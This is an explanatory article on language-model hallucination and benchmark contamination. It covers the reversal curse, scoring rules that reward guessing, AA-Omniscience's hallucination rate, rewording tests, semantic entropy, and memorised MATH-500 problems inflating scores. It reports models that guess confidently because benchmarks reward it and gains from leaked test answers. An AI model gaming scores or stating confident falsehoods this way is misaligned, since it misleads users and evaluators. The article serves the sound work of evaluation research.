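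Models trained on repetitions of one statement often gave answers that were only roughly right, and they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. Models trained on varied examples did better under strict grading. Training on 24 varied prompts that asked for the fact or paraphrased it also helped, even though none showed how to apply it.

A model knows a fact robustly only if it can still recall it when the question is reworded. Training on the fact in many different sentences prepares a model for this better than training on a hundred copies of one sentence. A leaked test question may be an extreme case of such repetition, since it can appear in the training data many times in the same words.

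### Facts learned in one direction

Varied wording also matters because a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to use it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but named the famous child only 33% of the time when given the parent. Models that learned invented facts in the form "A is B" also failed to answer questions that started from B.

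The training objective makes this less surprising. Learning from the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but does not directly make his name more probable after hers. The failure also fits the account of recall by Geva and colleagues, in which early layers gather what the model has stored about the name in the question. If the question mentions only Pfeiffer, those layers would not gather what is stored about Tom Cruise. A model that has the sentence in its prompt can usually answer in either direction, so the failure concerns stored knowledge.

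A 2025 survey that Kalai and colleagues cite still lists the reversal curse among the causes of hallucination. The GPT-4 figures are now old, though, and shouldn't be used to estimate the error rates of 2026 models. A newer model may still have the underlying problem even if it answers a reversed question correctly. The training text may state the fact in both directions, as it now does for Tom Cruise's mother, partly because so many people have written about this example. A model that writes out its reasoning can also think of candidates and check each one in the direction it learned. A better test of instant recall uses a fact that appears in only one direction in the training text, but few testers outside the AI companies can arrange that.

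### Why tests reward a guess

Gaps in pretraining explain why a model lacks a fact, but not why it gives a date instead of declining to answer. Developers can teach models to decline, as Anthropic did with the question about Michael Batkin. Kalai and colleagues also claim that the usual way of grading models works against such training.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point more, on average, than abstaining. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer rated fair that contains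 a false statement.

They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, each error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain. An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. Under ordinary grading the 60% guess would have earned 0.6.

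India's engineering entrance exam deducts points for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues want established AI benchmarks to do the same. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would change much while the main rankings still reward guessing.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about causes is harder to establish. Developers choose their own training rewards, and could penalise errors however public benchmarks score them. The argument therefore assumes that developers want to rank high on these benchmarks and so train their models to do what the benchmarks reward. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of grading rules, not an experiment that changes the rules and measures the effect on models.

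A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a false birthday will output it whether the confidence threshold is 0.75 or 0.9.

### Accuracy and guessing on AA-Omniscience

The AI testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that counts errors against a model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. The company revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words without search or other tools.

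The net score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and abstaining does neither, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. The company also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

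The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is different from the share of all answers that are false, though people often confuse the two.

A model with a lower hallucination rate can make more errors, because the rate is calculated only over the questions the model didn't get right. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. The first gets 900 right, gets 60 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 60/100, or 60%, but it is wrong on only 6% of all the questions. The second gets 200 right, gets 160 wrong and declines 640. Its rate is 160/800, or 20%, but it is wrong on 16% of all the questions.

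The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is therefore (100 − accuracy) × rate, with accuracy in per cent and the rate as a fraction. The table applies this to models that Artificial Analysis tested in autumn 2026. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

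| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | second-highest | 59 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65 | 50 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 11 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 4 | about 2 |

The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis reported only that its accuracy was second to Claude Fable 5.2's. If Astra's accuracy was near the 68% that the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 reached, it gave wrong answers to about 19% of all the questions, not 59%.

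Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by about 65 points to 58. With a penalty of 1 point, Carbon leads by 54 to 48. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Carbon about 44 points and Claude about 13, though models told about that penalty might decline more often and score differently. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Claude because it gets more right, while someone who can't check may be better off with Carbon because it declines more often.

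These models ran at high or maximum reasoning effort, so the figures show how often models still state something false when they have time to think but can't look anything up, not how often their quick answers are wrong. Rates from different versions of the test aren't comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the previous version (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and 4% on the new one.

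The questions are private partly to prevent leaks. When the company launched the new version, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated, and models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. So public release doesn't seem to have inflated scores on this benchmark, though an average across many models could hide a leak that helped one of them.

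A model's tendency to guess can change much faster than its knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's flagship model had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of this improvement must have come from declining to answer more often, which fits the view that guessing is partly a habit that training can alter. New grading rules may not have caused the change, since OpenAI could have had other reasons for it.

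AA-Omniscience scores a wrong answer the same whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to retrieve it. More exposure in training could help in the first case, but a model that already learned the fact might retrieve it if the question were worded differently.

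## One question in thirty wordings: separating missing facts from misapplied ones

When a model gets a question wrong, a tester can ask it again in several different wordings. If any of them gets the right answer, the model probably has the fact and failed to apply it; otherwise, the fact may be missing. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a systematic test.

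Researchers often don't check whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 conference papers on hallucination and examined 31 of them in detail. About 14 of the 31 concluded that models need outside knowledge, and about ten of those had never tried rewording the questions.

### Three labels for wrong answers

Without adding hints, the tester varies the wording of each question, the instruction that goes with it (such as "Return a concise answer only"), and the sampling setting, which controls how often the model picks a less probable token. Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases, three answer-only instructions and five sampling settings, which gives 450 possible combinations per question.

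The replies determine the label:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version gets the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but in at least one the model declines or expresses doubt.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer with no expression of doubt. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.

Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning wrong answers given without any expression of doubt, whatever probability the model assigned them.

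A single reply can decide the label. One "I don't know" among hundreds of wrong answers moves a question from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, even if the model answered the original wording with a flat falsehood. The rule also ignores rewordings when the model gets the original question right, so passing it doesn't establish robust knowledge. (Testers who suspect a leaked benchmark item reword it for the opposite reason, to see whether a right answer disappears.)

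### The Moses illusion

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect in 1981, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on it.

Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but people who knew the relevant facts still answered four faulty questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. The figure fell to 26.5% for true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name. The illusion was stronger when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and it vanished when Nixon replaced Noah.

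Lynne Reder, who ran the game-show experiments, and Axel Cleeremans explained the illusion by partial matching. People compare only parts of a question with what they remember, and a close enough match triggers the answer. A rival explanation is that people notice the mistake and politely ignore it. Reder and Kusbit tested this by asking some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small mistakes. If people notice a mistake first, overlooking it should take an extra step, but participants found this easier than answering literally.

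Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and always included "can't say" as an option. The students still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong with them. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced this "Moses illusion" only slightly.

Earlier language models made similar mistakes. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on new questions of this type, such as where whales have their gills, and found that the errors disappeared in GPT-4.

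The questions in the rewording test don't contain false names like Moses. Kim and colleagues borrow only the idea that someone can know a fact and still give an answer that conflicts with it. A wrong answer associated with the subject, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, could fit that description, but the test doesn't identify what caused an error.

### Results from two models

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and short factual questions with checkable answers from SimpleQA. They labelled the errors once with the three answer-only instructions, and again after adding a fourth that invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

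| Label | Answer-only instructions (% of errors) | "I don't know" also invited (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62 | 64 |
| Confabulation | 36 | 4 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2 | 32 |

When invited to, the models admitted doubt at least once on most of the questions that had counted as confabulations. But because one admission is enough to change the label, they may still have given false answers to most versions of those questions. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how often a model would confabulate for a user who adds the invitation to a prompt.

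The researchers then used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, running them on only the original questions. Seven of the detectors relied on uncertainty. With answer-only instructions, they missed an average of 34.2% of confabulations and 35.6% of semantic illusions. With the invitation, they missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, while the miss rate for semantic illusions barely changed.

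The remaining confabulations were those the models had stated without doubt in every version, so it makes sense that uncertainty signals often missed them. The seven methods varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Under both sets of instructions, the detectors were best at flagging expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore get a good overall score partly by flagging questions on which the model will express doubt anyway.

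The labels also predicted which errors a method could correct. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which fits the idea that confabulations often involve missing facts. These methods still failed on most confabulations, perhaps because the material they supplied did not contain the needed fact.

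### Could one right answer be luck?

The test gives a guessing model many chances. If each guess has a probability *p* of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model with a 5% chance of guessing a country would get it right at least once in 30 attempts 79% of the time. Even a model guessing a birthday blindly, with one chance in 365, would get it right at least once in 450 attempts 71% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat itself, so the true figures are lower. But a lucky guess could still cause a missing fact to be counted as a "semantic illusion".

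Kim and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that bear on this. First, they checked whether the paraphrases contained hints, by measuring how much each one changed the probability of the right answer:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

Here *A* is the right answer, *Q* the original question and *V* the paraphrase. The values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so paraphrases in general revealed little about the answer. A particular paraphrase that got a correct answer could still have contained a hint, or the model could have been right by chance.

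The second piece of evidence is the most useful. For the median semantic illusion, the right answer appeared in 17% of the versions for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four out of 30. That is far more than blind guessing would produce on a question with hundreds of possible answers, but a model choosing among six or seven plausible countries would do about as well. Half of the semantic illusions had lower shares, and the rule sets no minimum share.

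Third, the labels were fairly stable. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed with those from all 30 at a score of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some agreement was inevitable because the ten came from the same 30. Across sampling settings, Llama's replies had identical wording only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The labels are therefore not just noise, but a model that guesses from a short list would also produce a stable label, because it would keep getting the occasional right answer.

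The 62% probably includes some lucky guesses, and the paper doesn't establish how many. One way to find out would be to run the test on questions about events after a model's training data ended and count how many it classifies as semantic illusions. Requiring more than one right answer would also help guard against lucky guesses.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words that don't contain the answer. It counted as known only if the model also passed four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. The model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

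GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Obscure facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much less likely to be recalled. So when a large model gives a quick wrong answer about something on Wikipedia, it has often stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

The result doesn't extend to every rare fact, since developers are likely to prioritize Wikipedia in training, while a stranger's birthday may appear nowhere in the training data. The leading passage also gives the model clues that a bare question lacks. Some failures came from reversed questions, which are a harder test than rewording.

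### Why failing every version does not prove a fact is missing

Testing more wordings of a question can reclassify an error from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because later wrong answers don't cancel a right one. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting can't reach.

The bound should also include questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, because they too had no right answer in any version. Adding them gives 38% of errors with answer-only instructions and 36% with the invitation, a much smaller change than the drop from 36% to 4% suggests. Lucky guesses can also make the bound too low by hiding some facts that are missing.

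A model may have a fact in its weights even if no wording of the question brings it out. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

A first token is a hint because it rules out most other answers, so Sok and colleagues compared right beginnings with wrong ones of the same answer type and prior probability. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently, even when these weren't among their own top candidates, so they held some information about answers they had failed to give. But when the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the answer key, accuracy improved little, because the models ranked their own wrong beginnings higher.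 *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which models ranked some correct answers above the wrong alternatives but failed to produce them in 1,000 attempts.

The rewording test, like all these experiments, requires an answer key. Without one, a user who asks a question 30 ways and gets the right answer four times has no direct way of knowing which four are correct.

### Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement

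A user without an answer key can still check whether a model's answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a widely used measure of this agreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed that determines which tokens the model picks. Another model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

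The semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where *p_c* is the probability of group *c*. The simplest version uses the share of answers that fall in the group. Suppose a model gives ten answers about a painter's birthplace, of which four mean Lyon, three Paris, two Marseille and one Lille. The entropy is

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

If all ten answers mean Lyon, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0. The table compares some possible results.

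| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different wrong birthdays | 2.30 |
| Four Lyon, three Paris, two Marseille, one Lille | 1.28 |
| Six right, four giving the same wrong answer | 0.67 |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 |
| The right answer ten times | 0 |

High entropy is a useful warning that a model is guessing. But the last two rows have the same score, so a user can't tell from low entropy whether a repeated answer is true.

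Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five question sets. Its average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every difference in wording as a disagreement. The models are now old, but the result shows that many of their errors varied between attempts.

### Errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked separately at errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.52 on repeated ones, which is close to chance. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, since a repeated error has an entropy of about zero.

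The results for other detectors are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that they fail. The AUROC for the probability of the answer fell from 0.85 to 0.62. The AUROC for a classifier trained on the model's internal states fell less, from 0.93 to 0.79.

Larger models gave fewer inconsistent wrong answers, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models or slightly more often. But different models often repeated different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one. A second model from another family may therefore catch errors that more samples from the first would miss.

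This may help less with popular misconceptions, which many models could learn from the same kinds of text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Koriat found a similar problem with deceptive questions, where people felt sure of an answer that was usually wrong.

Written reasoning can make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence for an answer that follows written reasoning, even though the models made fewer errors with reasoning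 on.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from Kim and colleagues. They mean an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so it changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly under identical instructions. In the rewording test, an error like this would count as a semantic illusion.

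The table shows how the two definitions apply to a question that a model first got wrong, assuming that it never expresses doubt.

| Answers on further attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | confabulation | confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | not a confabulation | confabulation |

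The two papers share an author, Yarin Gal, but agree only on the middle row, which includes the three false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Semantic entropy can be good at detecting what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations and still miss every error in the last row.

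## MATH-500: finishing a problem from part of its text

A model that gives the same right answer ten times may have worked it out each time, or it may have memorised the test question. To check for memorisation, a tester can show the model only part of the question and see whether it supplies the rest.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested models on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition-style maths problems. They gave the models the first 40, 60 or 80% of each problem's text and had them continue it. They then counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly and how often it contained the right answer.

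One prompt read "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B added "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n^{th}$ power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B turned the same opening into a different problem about divisors. The models could write out a solution after completing the problem, so their answers were not instant. But reasoning cannot recover $2^{24}$ from that opening, so Qwen must have memorized it.

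The table compares MATH-500 with LiveMathBench, in a version released in May 2025, after the models.

| Model and problems | Rest reproduced from 40% (%) | From 60% (%) | From 80% (%) | Right answer from 60% (%) | Right answer from full text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 8.2 | 21.2 | 40.2 | 30.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
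| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The exact reproductions are the best evidence of a leak. Some endings are easy to guess, which probably explains much of Llama's 17.8%, but guessing can't explain how the maths version of Qwen finished 39% of the problems from less than half of their text. The answers are weaker evidence because Qwen's low score on partial LiveMathBench problems partly reflects their difficulty. It solved only 7% of them even with the full text.

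Results on AIME, an American competition, support the same conclusion. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025, though each year has only 30 problems. But a model won't necessarily memorise a published problem. The same model completed just 0.4% of MinervaMath, an older public set. The test also can't measure how many points a leak adds to a score, because that requires leaking questions on purpose.

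An appendix reports similar results for the newer Qwen3 models. Given 60% of the text, the base models completed 22% (4 billion weights), 32% (8 billion) and 44% (14 billion) of the MATH-500 problems, and none from LiveMathBench. The versions trained further as assistants completed only 5 to 7% of the MATH-500 problems. This further training teaches a model to reply to text rather than continue it, so the lower rates don't show that it erased the memorized problems. The 14-billion-weight assistant still answered 25% of the cut-off problems correctly.

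### Gains from random rewards

The leak also affects research on training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with the right answer, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these rewards with coin flips. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse.

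A researcher who tests a new training method only on Qwen and MATH-500 could therefore report a large gain from a method that teaches the model nothing. Some of the gain may only recover performance the model already had. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat formatting cut the untrained model's score from 72.2% to 50.6%. Training with random rewards brought it back up to about 71%, so the model may largely have learned to cope with the formatting.

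To see whether random rewards help without a leak, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to work out. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. They gave partial credit instead:

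$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the right one, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.002, or about 0.8.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

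Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from leaked answers and not from Qwen's strength in mathematics. The control, long decimal arithmetic, supports this but is less decisive than they suggest. It differs from competition problems in many ways besides leakage, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. A closer control would use new competition problems of matched difficulty.

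### Memorised answers or a useful habit

Shao and colleagues have a different explanation, based on the model's habit of writing code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. It got about 61% of those problems right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions containing code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The model also stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by repeating old answers.

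Random rewards can strengthen a model's habit because of a detail in the training algorithm. Their upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average, but the algorithm also limits how far that probability can move in one round, typically to within 20% of its old value. Under random rewards, a token that passes a limit gets pushed back. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed back up or down. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it can only be pushed back up, and text the model was already likely to write becomes more likely.

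Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but argue that it strengthens memorised answers. The explanations overlap. Some of the solutions Qwen produced from cut-off problems contained Python code, and if the training data included worked solutions in code, starting with Python could also help the model recall them. In a revised summary from February 2026, Shao and colleagues give more weight to the algorithm's bias, and say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

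In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for memory. They trained Qwen with incorrect rewards and tracked perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text rose, as if the model were getting worse at language but better at producing these answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers also found neurons in the middle layers that they could turn up or down to strengthen or weaken the effect.

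But for these tests of the model's internals, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That nearly assumes the conclusion, since a model that had learned to use its skills better would show the same change. Qwen could also complete hardly any of the problems in MinervaMath, one of their main test sets.

Other studies found gains that a leak or a coding habit can't easily explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama, trained with uninformative rewards, improved on two kinds of logic puzzle while almost never using code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the algorithm's bias is not a useful signal, and that stronger models benefit from random rewards because most of their solutions are right, so fewer mistakes are reinforced.

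Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, that random rewards can raise a model's scores without a leak. They gave random rewards to two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and the other from just after its developers had added more selective, task-focused text, and tested both on newly generated arithmetic. When both copies were trained on the same solutions with the same random rewards, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 or 13.7 points, depending on which copy had written the solutions, while the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9.

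Another test replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. These prompts contained no problem to remember, so the training must have strengthened a general way of responding. However, the averages were much lower than the best runs, and the task-focused text may have contained similar problems, which would be contamination in the looser sense.

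These results show that random rewards can help without leaked answers, but they don't show that this happened with Qwen on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings. There is much stronger evidence for the leak than for its role in the gains.

### Hiding an answer option

The partial-prompt test suits long problems. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can instead hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is right, and ask for the missing text. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and a blank. A model that fills the blank with "argon", the original option, may have seen the question, but it may also have guessed, since there are few common gases.

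Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with six models on 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time, and at least half of its words 46% of the time. When one word of the question was missing, they supplied it 47% of the time. Combining the two tests, Reddy and Karmakar conclude that models had memorised 72.5% of the questions.

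That figure is almost certainly too high, because it comes from comparing the missing-word results with the success rate of picking words at random from a vocabulary. Context makes many words easy to guess. A reader can complete "Which planet is ___ to the Sun?" without having seen it in a test. A fair comparison would run the same test on unpublished questions.

DeepSeek-R1's results are also odd. It reproduced at least half of the hidden option's words 77% of the time, more than any other model, but never matched an option or a missing word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that it had memorised the ideas but not the wording. A simpler possibility is that the scoring mishandled long replies, which would contain many of the right words but never match exactly.

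### Rewording the question

Reddy and Karmakar also checked whether models lost accuracy when 100 MMLU questions from six subjects were reworded. GPT-4o wrote a plain rewording of each question and an indirect version that described people or things instead of naming them. An indirect question might refer to "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" instead of Lincoln.

| Model | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Indirect (%) |
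|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The drops could reflect harder wording instead of memory. With an indirect question, the model has to identify Lincoln before it can answer, which would lower accuracy even if the question had never been published.

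Faulty rewordings, unlike an extra step, might explain why plain rewording lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by about 14 points each. If GPT-4o changed the meaning of some questions, the answer key would be wrong for them, and the models that had been getting the most right would lose the most. GPT-4o did better on its own rewordings than on the originals. The study didn't control for any of this, for example by putting new questions through the same rewriting or checking whether people also found the rewritten versions harder.

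Reddy and Karmakar report that the indirect versions lowered accuracy most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and link this to their web search for leaked questions. But the search found the most matches in science and mathematics, and mathematics was among the subjects least affected by rewording. Average accuracy on the original questions also differs between their breakdowns, at 66% by subject and 61.5% by model, although the subjects were of roughly equal size. DeepSeek-R1's 29% on those questions is barely better than guessing, which again suggests a fault in the scoring. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much of these models' MMLU scores comes from memory.

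Rewording can also miss a leak, because a model may remember what a question asks and its answer without depending on the exact words.

### Checking whether examples help

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, CoDeC, which needs no rewriting. It puts one benchmark question before another and measures whether the model gives the second a higher or lower probability than when that question appears alone.

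They compare the model to a mathematician preparing for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An example can teach a lot to someone who has never seen an Olympiad problem, such as what style to expect and that every stated assumption matters, but it adds little for someone who has worked through all the past papers. If a model has memorised a dataset, an extra example can also disrupt its recall of the text that follows.

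For each item *x*, the change in the average log probability of its tokens is

$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{another item}) - \log p(x)$$

The dataset's score is the percentage of its items that the example makes less probable. On models with known training data, these scores separated datasets used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, usually because they resembled the training data or because their items were so varied that an example didn't help. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Formatting changes, such as adding the label "Question:", can lower the score. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

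A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a model has seen the test questions. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a type of question as well as memory of particular questions.

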